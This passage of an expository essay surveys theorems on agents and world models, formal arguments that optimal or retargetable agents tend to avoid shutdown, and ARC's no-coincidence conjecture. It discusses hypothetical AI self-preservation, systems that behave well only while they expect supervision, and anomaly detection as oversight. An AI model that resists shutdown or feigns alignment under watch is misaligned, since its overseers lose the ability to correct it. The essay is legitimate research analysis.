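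Suppose the first round is a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 30%, 60% or 90%, and the game is a bet on rain. If the regulator knows that the bet will break even at a 50% chance, it needs to store only whether the forecast was above 50%. If the bet might break even at either 50% or 75%, it should refuse both bets after a 30% forecast, take only the 50% bet after a 60% forecast, and take both after a 90% forecast. It must now remember which of the three forecasts it heard. Wentworth's general statement is:

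- *Repaired regulator*: for every regulator that maximises expected utility and stores as little information as possible, if for every two observations that justify different beliefs about the system there is a game in which the best play differs, then what the regulator stores is equivalent to the justified belief.

The game may depend on the pair of observations. If the quantifiers were reversed, a single game would have to separate every pair, and no single yes-or-no bet can separate three forecasts. Without the requirement to store as little as possible, the regulator must still store enough to recover the belief, but it might also store irrelevant details such as the forecaster's name.

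Other generalisations of the 1970 theorem change its notion of a model less. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and the response are fixed. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many artificial-life systems perform tasks with no apparent model. Its theorem concerns how an observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone could find a model inside the agent.

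### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Wentworth's regulator must be exactly optimal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) allows some error and varies the environment instead of the game. It describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as forcing a barometer to read low. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities.

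The agent is told which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

- *Robust agent*: for almost every environment and for every agent, if the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility.

The error in the model's probabilities is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. When δ is above zero, the model may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

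Their proof uses the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm, and an observer wants to learn the probability of a storm, which is 0.2. The observer proposes a mixture that forces a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The probability of a storm becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375. An optimal agent switches its prediction at that value of q, so the observer can solve q + p(1 − q) = 1/2 for the unknown probability p and recover 0.2.

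Interventions also reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose a barometer reads low and a storm follows 40% of the time, it reads high and the weather stays clear 40% of the time, and each mismatch occurs 10% of the time. These figures fit equally well whether the weather drives the barometer or the barometer drives the weather. When someone forces the barometer to read low, however, the probability of a storm is 50% if the weather drives the barometer and 80% if the barometer drives the weather. An agent that correctly takes shelter only when the probability exceeds 65% will therefore take shelter in the second case but not the first, so its choice shows the causal direction.

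"Almost every" excludes environments whose parameters are tuned so precisely that they would have probability zero if drawn at random from a continuous distribution. For example, one variable might change the spread of another but never its average, so it has no effect on expected utility and the agent's decisions cannot reveal its influence. The theorem also assumes that some change in the environment would change the best decision, and that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. The second assumption rules out most agents that act over time.

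### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act over time in one fixed environment. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function, with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent sees the whole state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

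A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n basic goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several sequences of at most n basic goals. The agent is a deterministic rule that picks an action given the history and the goal. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. A world model is an estimate of the transition probability for each combination of state, action and next state.

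- *General agent*: there is one procedure such that, for every environment of this kind, every agent with failure rate at most δ on all goals up to depth n, and every transition, the procedure computes from the agent's choices an estimate p̂ of the transition's probability p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has probability 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 201 must estimate that probability to within 0.053. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals up to depth 1,801, so even a mostly unsuccessful agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The guarantee is weak for rare events: if the transition probability is 0.001, the first agent's error can be as large as 0.0033, so its estimate could be zero.

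The procedure makes the agent bet on an outcome with its first action. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. An observer gives the robot the goal of either waving first and then having the door open on at most k of ten pushes, or beeping first and then having it open on more than k. The robot cannot affect how often a push works, so it can only choose which result to aim for, and its first action shows its choice.

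The door opens at most twice in ten pushes with probability 38%, and at most three times with probability 65%. An optimal robot therefore beeps when k is 2 or less and waves when k is 3 or more, and the observer estimates the probability that a push opens the door as 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 50% may pick the less likely result as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It might switch from beeping to waving anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, which gives estimates from 0.2 to 0.4. With a thousand pushes, the same failure rate gives estimates between 0.294 and 0.306. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every transition.

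N pushes correspond to a goal of depth 2N + 1, which is why depth reduces the error. The proof also uses far fewer goals than the statement requires, only about one per transition for each value of k.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

An agent that pursues only goals for the very next step need not encode any of these probabilities. Suppose the goal is for the door to be open at the next step, and the robot pushes instead of waiting. Pushing must then be at least as likely to work as waiting, but the probabilities could be 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. The robot only has to compare the two actions with each other, not one action's chance of success with its chance of failure.

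Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices for next-step goals place no bounds on any single transition probability. A table of these choices gives one action for each state and next-step goal. In an environment where every action has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so any such table is optimal whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the table cannot rule out that environment, and so cannot exclude any value between 0 and 1 for a given probability. A short-sighted agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

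### Agents that satisfy one theorem and not another

The regulator that always keeps the window closed satisfies the premises of the good regulator theorem, but it cannot pursue goals on request or adapt if the window breaks. The other theorems do not apply to it.

Suppose an agent knows every transition probability in a world whose state includes both the barometer and the weather, and plans perfectly from this knowledge. It satisfies the premises of *General agent* at every depth with δ = 0. But the transition probabilities can be the same whether the weather causes the barometer reading or the reading causes the weather within a time step. If someone forces the barometer to read low, the agent can't tell whether to take shelter, and it will choose wrongly in one of the two possible worlds. In that world it fails the premise of *Robust agent* for small δ. Richens and colleagues use the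 general form of this example to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

An agent can also satisfy *Robust agent* without satisfying *General agent*. A storm forecaster whose predictions remain optimal under every intervention has a causal model of everything relevant to its forecasts, but it may be unable to pursue any other goal. So the comparison between the two theorems is about what the agents know, not what they can do.

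### Objections to the premises

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires an agent to withstand local interventions on all the environment's variables, and they list the size of this set of changes as a limitation. They expect, but do not prove, that an agent robust to a smaller set would still encode some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. They assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, but mainly to simplify the proofs, so they expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions do. The reference list of *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) includes a later paper on this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

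The theorem in *General agent* assumes a bounded failure rate on every goal, and a natural objection is that no real system has one. Richens and colleagues tested agents without such a bound in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities, and at depth 50 its average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Because these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, the experiment is evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

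The failure rate is also relative to the best possible agent, so the premise covers goals that even that agent would almost always fail to reach. The simplified procedure uses questions such as whether the door is more likely to open ten times in a row or to stay shut 34 times in a row. Each outcome has a probability of about six in a million or less, and the agent must still choose well between them. An evaluator who only watched outcomes would need millions of attempts to notice a bad choice.

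A limit that matters more for safety is that the theorem assumes every state can be reached from every other, which excludes environments with irreversible changes. For example, it doesn't cover a cleaning robot that can break a vase but not restore it.

The theorem also does not establish that the agent uses the model. The policy determines the transition probabilities, but Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show that the agent plans with them. They nevertheless hope that developers could extract such models from capable agents and use them to check the safety of plans. If success is measured by the agent's own model of the environment instead of the real environment, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This variant assumes that the agent already has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

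The assumption that the agent never randomises affects the result. On each of the either-or goals, an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first action and then does its best succeeds with probability one half, whatever the transition probability is. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore at most 50%, yet its first actions give no information about that probability. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version for agents that randomise, which requires the failure rate δ to be below one half. For a transition with probability 0.3 and a thousand attempts, his bound on the error is about 0.020 at a failure rate of 10%, compared with 0.015 for agents that never randomise. It rises to 0.034 at a failure rate of 45% and grows without limit as the rate approaches one half.

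Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and he weakens what the agent must be able to do. The original theorem covers all goals of depth n, and their number grows doubly exponentially with n. He needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. The number of these goals grows singly exponentially, and his estimate from them has an error of order log n/n instead of 1/√n.

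## Typical-case claims: what "most goals lead to power-seeking" averages over

The theorems about world models cover every agent that meets their premises. The intuition that capable agents will seek power or survival whatever their goals can't be made into a theorem of that form, because some goals require neither. For example, an agent whose only goal is to shut down will not resist shutdown. People therefore say that *most* goals, or *almost any* goal, would lead an agent to seek power. This is a typical-case claim, which is incomplete without a specified distribution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that means such as self-preservation and resources would help an agent for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", but it doesn't include a way to measure either range.

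### A fork with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down for good, or right, which lets it choose among three other final outcomes, a, b and c. A goal gives each of the four outcomes a score, and the agent picks the one with the highest score.

If the four scores are drawn independently from any one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest score, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. Suppose instead that the scores of a, b and c are uniform between 0 and 1, while the shutdown score is uniform between 0 and 2. Half the time the shutdown score is above 1 and is therefore the highest, and otherwise it is the highest one time in four. The agent goes right only 37.5% of the time. If 90% of goals favour shutdown, it goes right 10% of the time.

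The environment is the same in all three cases, but "most goals lead the agent to keep its options open" is true only in the first.

The agent's patience matters too. If it cares only about the next state, it compares shutdown with the room, and if their scores are independent and identically distributed, it chooses the room half the time.

### Counting permutations

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the best-known formal version. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

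POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s) is the return of the best policy for R starting from s, and E is the average over the draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the expected value of one reward, and the room has power 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three rewards.

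This definition also contains a distribution. Under one that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power of all, as Turner and colleagues point out. Their solution is to compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. The scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on a, b or c in the other 18, and any four distinct scores give the same split. The general statement, which also holds for distributions over reward functions, is:

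- *Permutation count*: in every environment with the right symmetry, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other action.

The proof takes each permutation in which shutdown has the highest score and swaps that score with a's, which gives a permutation in which a has the highest score. Different permutations give different results, so at least as many permutations favour going right as favour going left.

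The swap works only because the environment has a symmetry. Turner and colleagues require that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, meaning that swapping the labels of states in pairs can turn every pattern of visits available after the second action into one available after the first. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward, only the states where it ends up matter, so it is enough that swapping shutdown with state *a* turns "stay shut down forever" into "stay in *a* forever". If the agent discounts future reward, the patterns must match step by step. The fork meets this stricter condition only if the path to shutdown passes through a one-state corridor that matches the room.

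A shut-down agent can't reach any other state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules of movement but replacing its score with arbitrary rewards. Most ways of rearranging those rewards among the game's states make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost. Keeping options open can also be harmless. Their theorem suggests that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer options.

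*Permutation count* is worst-case over reward functions and typical-case over the permutations of each one, and it weights every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier than others. Suppose that each goal gives 1 to a favourite outcome and 0 to the rest, and that the favourite is shutdown 90% of the time, with a, b and c, the outcomes on the right, sharing the other 10%. Permuting the outcomes gives four versions of this distribution, one for each outcome that could get the 90%. In three of them the agent goes right about 97% of the time. In the fourth, the original, it goes right 10% of the time. The theorem's count of three versions to one is correct, but someone who knows which version is real should ignore it.

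*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one of the theorems as a claim that moving into the larger region tends to be optimal no matter what credences (degrees of belief) one has about the reward function. "Tends" refers to the permutations of those credences, which is easy to miss in a summary. The claim covers someone with a 90% credence that the agent favours shutdown, but it doesn't imply that this person should expect the agent to move into the larger region.

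An action that leads to a state with more power can still be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment where, with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. Power is an average over reward functions, so large gains for a few of them can raise it without making the action optimal for most.

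### Decision rules that do not optimise

Real systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal policy with any rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns choice probabilities. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if n permutations each turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of the resulting parameters are the same. The paper proves that, for such a rule, at least n times as many permutations of any parameter favour B as favour A. Among the permutations that favour either set, at least n/(n + 1) therefore favour B.

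Their example is a Pac-Man agent that can end up with a ghost (and die), a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can go to these three outcomes in six ways:

| Decision rule | Favours survival | Tie | Favours death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random, strongly weighted towards high utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among utilities of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
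| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under each of the first four rules. By their own figures, only a third do under the fourth rule, and the rest tie. The theorem still holds for the fourth rule because no permutation favours death. The last rule ignores its parameter, so it can't be retargeted and the theorem does not apply.

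An agent that always picks the outcome it values least survives as often as one that picks the outcome it values most. The tendency therefore comes from the larger number of outcomes available to an agent that survives, and the proof assumes neither intelligence nor a wish to survive. Capability still matters, because a decision rule must be able to reach the extra outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game with several rooms, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward based on the items collected. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an algorithm that explored better could leave the room if the reward favoured items found elsewhere. They speculate that better training methods will in general be more retargetable.

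The same game shows that what most rewards favour can depend on whether we permute rewards over actions or over states. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If rewards attach to actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, it climbs down in only one of every five permutations. If rewards instead attach to the states that the agent can reach, most permutations favour climbing down, because survival leaves more states within reach.

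### From the theorems to trained systems

To conclude that a particular trained system will probably avoid shutdown, one needs several premises that the theorems don't supply:

- *Goal*: in new situations, the system behaves like an agent pursuing a goal, or at least like a retargetable rule.
- *Reach*: the system can carry out the plans that lead to the extra outcomes, and it cares enough about the future to do so.
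- *Symmetry*: the real environment contains the copies that the proofs require.
- *Draw*: training is about as likely to produce one permutation of a goal as another.

Concern about human disempowerment requires the further premise that a system gains its options at people's expense. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when this happens.

Turner himself has questioned *Goal*. He argues that reward changes a network during training, but the network need not end up pursuing it. *Symmetry* is hard to check outside games, because real tasks hide part of the state and irregular randomness can destroy exact copies. Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to generalise to such cases but did not prove it.

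The most common objection is to *Draw*. Developers choose a reward function to produce the behaviour they want, rather than at random. They then keep training until they get that behaviour, so permutations that lead to bad behaviour should be rarer than a count suggests.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply that training constrains an agent's goal only in the situations the training data cover. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's actions in its training states are optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels with a coin at the far end learned behaviour that fits two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

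The agent then arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down. The shutdown state and the states reachable from the new one did not appear in training, so permuting their rewards doesn't change the rewards received in training. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, Krakovna and Kramar swap the shutdown reward with the reward of a state that the agent can revisit repeatedly. If the agent is patient enough, its discounted visits to that state add up to more than one, while it visits the shutdown state only once, so after the swap it does better by staying on. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and ten more for each return, the discount factor must exceed about 0.93. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

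In the fork, this gives at least 3/4, the same figure as before, but the real share can be much higher because the agent now receives the shutdown reward only once. Suppose the scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent ends up in a, b or c, its discounted visits add up to 9, so shutdown is optimal only if its score is more than nine times the best of the other three, which happens less than once in 2,900 draws. In the fork as Turner and colleagues would model it, a shut-down agent receives the shutdown reward at every later step, and an agent maximising average reward chooses shutdown in a quarter of draws. Whether the agent receives the shutdown reward once or at every later step is a modelling choice, and neither option is obviously right.

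The proof has some gaps that a careful statement would close. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training draws a goal uniformly from the compatible set. But doubling every reward in a compatible goal gives another compatible goal, so the set is unbounded and no uniform distribution on it exists. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 fixes this without affecting the swaps. The swaps could also take a goal out of the set. If an action the agent never took in training leads to an unseen state, a swap that raises that state's reward could make that action better than the one the agent took. The definition of "optimal in training" must therefore exclude rewards in unseen states.

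The larger problem is that the reply narrows the set of goals but still draws at random from what is left. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which draws on these theorems to discuss human override, similarly argues that the reply moves the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training without removing it. It also says that whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question. A neural network that learns to value some states will tend to value similar ones, so the rewards it implicitly assigns to unseen states are unlikely to be interchangeable. The theorem also requires that shutdown never occurred in training. If developers train a system to accept shutdown, that training constrains the reward for shutdown, so the proof can no longer swap it with the reward for another state.

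A skewed distribution need not be reassuring, however. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could favour goals that lead to power-seeking. A system with broad misaligned goals would behave well, and so earn high reward, as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would then reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. If this is right, such goals are more common among trained systems than they would be if goals were drawn at random. The argument replaces the uniform draw with a claim about which goals training rewards, and this claim needs its own evidence.

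### Random desires in decision theory

Philosophers have studied the same intuition without Markov decision processes. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires and asks what its rationality alone would let us predict. He represents desires as a score for every way the world could turn out. The desires are "sampled randomly" if every world has the same expected score, each score is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that expectation, and learning some scores gives no information about others. Under these conditions Gallow proves a result that seems to contradict Turner's:

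- *Even odds*: for any one-off decision and any two available acts, randomly sampled desires are as likely to favour one act as the other.

In the fork, suppose that a die decides which of a, b and c the agent gets after going right. The agent then compares the shutdown score with the average of the other three. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent goes right half the time. If the agent itself will choose among a, b and c, three of its four plans begin by going right. With identically distributed scores, each plan is equally likely to be the best, so the probability of going right is again 3/4. The rise from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from the agent's later choices, not from survival itself.

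Gallow counts this bias towards acts that allow more choices later as one of three real biases. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. If waiting has no penalty, the agent will wait on the first day four times in five. Another of the three is a bias towards preserving desires. An agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, while one that changes them in a certain way will always take the first prize. With identically distributed scores, keeping its desires is better for the agent two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, disputes the general claim and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

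The remaining bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act averages over many outcomes, so its expected score is rarely high enough to beat several rivals. This bias can work against seeking power. Suppose two plans begin by going left and three by going right, and each leads to one certain outcome. The agent goes right with probability 3/5. As the three plans on the right become less predictable, their expected scores all approach the average. In the limit, the agent goes right only if both outcomes on the left are below average, which happens a quarter of the time. In a forum comment, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a decision someone had put to him.

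Keeping more choices open can also mean risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so if all else is equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. He also distinguishes whether power would be useful from whether pursuing it is rational. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt takes time and could fail. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, and that its true parts at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would by default lead to catastrophe.

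This conclusion depends on the distribution as much as Turner's does. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say Gallow's result holds at least under total ignorance about an AI system's goals, and they consider the strength of the convergence argument unsettled. Total ignorance poorly describes what we know about a system trained to do useful work. Gallow mentions the objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than anything else, but he sets it aside for the sake of argument.

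Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the intuition. He accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but doubts that it predicts much. Theorems that need substantial assumptions about goals or environments give the claim only limited support, and in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, *Permutation count* can't rank the two sides of the fork with two certain plans on the left and three unpredictable ones on the right. Exchanging labels can't turn a certain outcome into a spread of outcomes, so neither side contains a copy of the other.

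Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive where agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Turner's framework suggests one reason. If an agent could bring about any lasting outcome, its options would include a copy of every set of outcomes it could reach with certainty by a lesser route. Near-absolute power would then rank above nearly all the other options, however irregular the rest of the environment. Whether it was worth the effort and the risk of failure would still depend on what the agent wants.

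## Worst case on one side, typical case on the other: the no-coincidence conjecture

The theorems about power-seeking average over goals. The no-coincidence conjecture instead combines a worst-case requirement on one group of objects with a typical-case requirement on another. It grew out of an attempt to explain why mathematicians trust unproved claims.

One such claim is that π is a normal number, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would if the digits were random. Nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π is 0 or 1 from some point on. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) traces mathematicians' confidence that π is normal to what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If π ran out of 7s,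 there would be a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a clear bias in the first million digits, but those digits show no such bias.

Some apparent coincidences turn out to have reasons. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. It would be astonishing to get this close by luck when combining e, π and square roots. Number theorists can explain this by writing the number as a series whose first two terms, 640320³ and 744, are whole numbers and whose other terms are all tiny.

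Smaller coincidences need no reason. Gowers took five consecutive digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them as a number to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime, although only about 7% of numbers that size are. He could have chosen the digits in many other ways, and about 7% of those choices would also have given a prime. To count as outrageous, a coincidence must be unlikely even after we allow for the number of places where it could have happened. If each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits describes a claim with a 1% chance of being true, about ten of the claims will be true for no reason.

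The principle is an intuition because "reason" has no definition. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason "unproved and unprovable". *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) raises the possibility that the principle is true often enough to guide mathematicians but false in general. Mathematicians who rely on it avoid claims that would be true for no reason, so they may seldom meet a counterexample. That weakens the evidence from mathematical experience, which is the main evidence Gowers offers. He also limits a closely related principle to sufficiently natural statements.

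### Why a theory of neural networks needs the principle

A trained language model predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights does. The Alignment Research Center treats this as a surprising mathematical fact about the trained network, and hopes to explain such facts by analysing the network's internals. People would not need to understand the explanations, because a computer would use them to estimate the probability of harmful outputs too rare for testing to find. For example, if 100 inputs in a million lead to harmful outputs, a thousand random tests will usually miss all of them. The computer could also flag when the network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal internal reason, which is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

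All of this assumes that explanations exist for the whole network, not just for the parts that people find easy to interpret. The Alignment Research Center bases that assumption on the no-coincidence principle. Some researchers it spoke to shared the intuition and others did not, but neither side could offer much argument. In 2025 it published a formal version, partly to make the disagreement more concrete, and said that a refutation might lead it to change its research direction.

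### The conjecture, clause by clause

The objects are circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A hit is an input that ends in n zeros and whose output also ends in n zeros. A circuit has property P if it has no hits. The conjecture is:

- *No-coincidence*: there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a reversible circuit C and an explanation π, such that (a) for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept, and (b) for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

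A circuit is reversible if each of its gates is one-to-one. Different inputs then always give different outputs, so the circuit permutes the 2³ⁿ possible strings. To define a random reversible circuit, the Alignment Research Center suggests a distribution over circuits with n² layers. Each layer randomly sorts the 3n wires into groups of three and feeds each group into a gate drawn uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

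The conjecture fixes V before the circuit C, since a V chosen separately for each circuit could have the right answer built in. The explanation is chosen last, so it can depend on the circuit. Its length limit stops it from listing the outputs for all the inputs that end in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center believes an explanation not much longer than the circuit's description would probably be enough.

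For n = 10, the circuit acts on 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. A random gate maps any three bits to three uniformly random bits, so a random circuit maps each input to a uniformly random string. That string ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so the expected number of these inputs whose outputs also end in ten zeros is exactly 1,024. If the outputs were also independent of each other, the chance of there being no such input would be (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, which is about e^−1024, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

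Real circuits are not truly random shuffles. Cryptographers conjecture only that no efficient test can tell a deep enough random reversible circuit from a random shuffle. We can still use the estimate to judge when having P would be an outrageous coincidence. At n = 20, there are about e^129,000 random circuits of the suggested kind, and the estimate gives each a chance of e^−1,048,576 of having P, so we should not expect even one to have it by luck. Some circuits have P because of an obvious structure. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is meant to capture the claim that every circuit with P has some such structure, which a short π can describe.

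At n = 10 the same count gives about e^14,800 circuits, and by the estimate a great many of them should have P by luck. These circuits don't threaten the conjecture, because V can test a circuit this small on all of the roughly one million relevant inputs. In general, circuits should start to have P by luck only once their gate count is within a small factor of 2ⁿ. Trying all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs then takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit, so V can check the circuit without an explanation.

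The statement should be restricted to sufficiently large n, a condition complexity theorists usually leave unstated, because it fails for n = 1. In that case, a random circuit is a single gate on three bits. Four of the eight strings end in 0, and P holds if the gate sends all four to strings that end in 1, which happens for one gate in 70. V must accept these circuits, which are about 1.4% of the total, so it can't reject 99%.

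### The drafts that failed

The Alignment Research Center first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and defined the coincidence as a circuit outputting 1 on every input. But in some natural distributions, such as deep layered circuits, most random circuits give the same output on every input. If even 2% of random circuits always output 1, V must accept that 2%, and the draft conjecture is false for a reason unrelated to explanations.

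Choosing a distribution in which random circuits behave like random functions makes the draft trivially true instead. Without using π, V can run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if it outputs 1 each time. A circuit that always outputs 1 passes, while a random circuit passes with probability 1/128, which is below 1%.

The next draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. Sampling doesn't help V here, because a random function outputs all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. With n = 100, V would need around 10³⁰ tests to tell such a function from a circuit that never outputs all zeros. But random circuits of this kind can still give the same output on every input, and any such circuit has the property unless that output is all zeros, so the property could again be common.

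Reversible circuits can't get stuck on one output, because they give different outputs for different inputs. The Alignment Research Center adopted them for this reason and expects the exact distribution not to matter much as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. But the choice of gates does matter. If every gate in a random circuit were a Toffoli gate, which flips one of its three bits when the other two are both 1, a string of zeros would pass through unchanged, and every random circuit would have a hit at the all-zeros input. The conjecture would then be trivially true, because V could accept exactly the circuits that contain any other gate. Drawing from all 40,320 gates avoids this.

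Other people tried to refute looser formulations with random logical formulas. One example has 100 true-or-false variables and 600 random clauses, each satisfied when at least one of three variables has its specified value. Such a list has, on average, about 0.00002 assignments that satisfy every clause, so almost every list has none. Yet resolution, a standard proof method, needs exponentially long proofs to show that a typical large list has none.

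It isn't a coincidence when a random list has no satisfying assignment, because chance predicts this, even though the fact seems to have no short explanation. It would be surprising for a random list to have a satisfying assignment, but then the assignment itself would be a short π, so a conjecture about satisfiable lists would be trivially true. The conjecture also turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason in an earlier setting, which involved counting triangles in random graphs. The property therefore has to be rare among random objects, and it has to be a claim that something is absent, because nobody knows a general form of short evidence for such claims. P seems to meet both conditions.

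### Why 99% and not 100%

A hit is short evidence that a circuit lacks P, so the question "does this circuit have P?" is in coNP. It is also as hard as any question in coNP, as the following construction shows. Take any circuit C that reads n bits and outputs one bit. Build a circuit C′ that acts on three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output of C′ ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. So C′ has P if and only if C never outputs 1. (The Alignment Research Center gives this construction in a footnote that states the last step backwards, with C′ having P if some input does make C output 1. Its conclusion about hardness is still right.)

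If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, each accepted π would be short evidence that a circuit has no hits. By the construction above, it would also be short evidence that an arbitrary circuit never outputs 1. Every true claim in coNP would then have short evidence, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a V exists.

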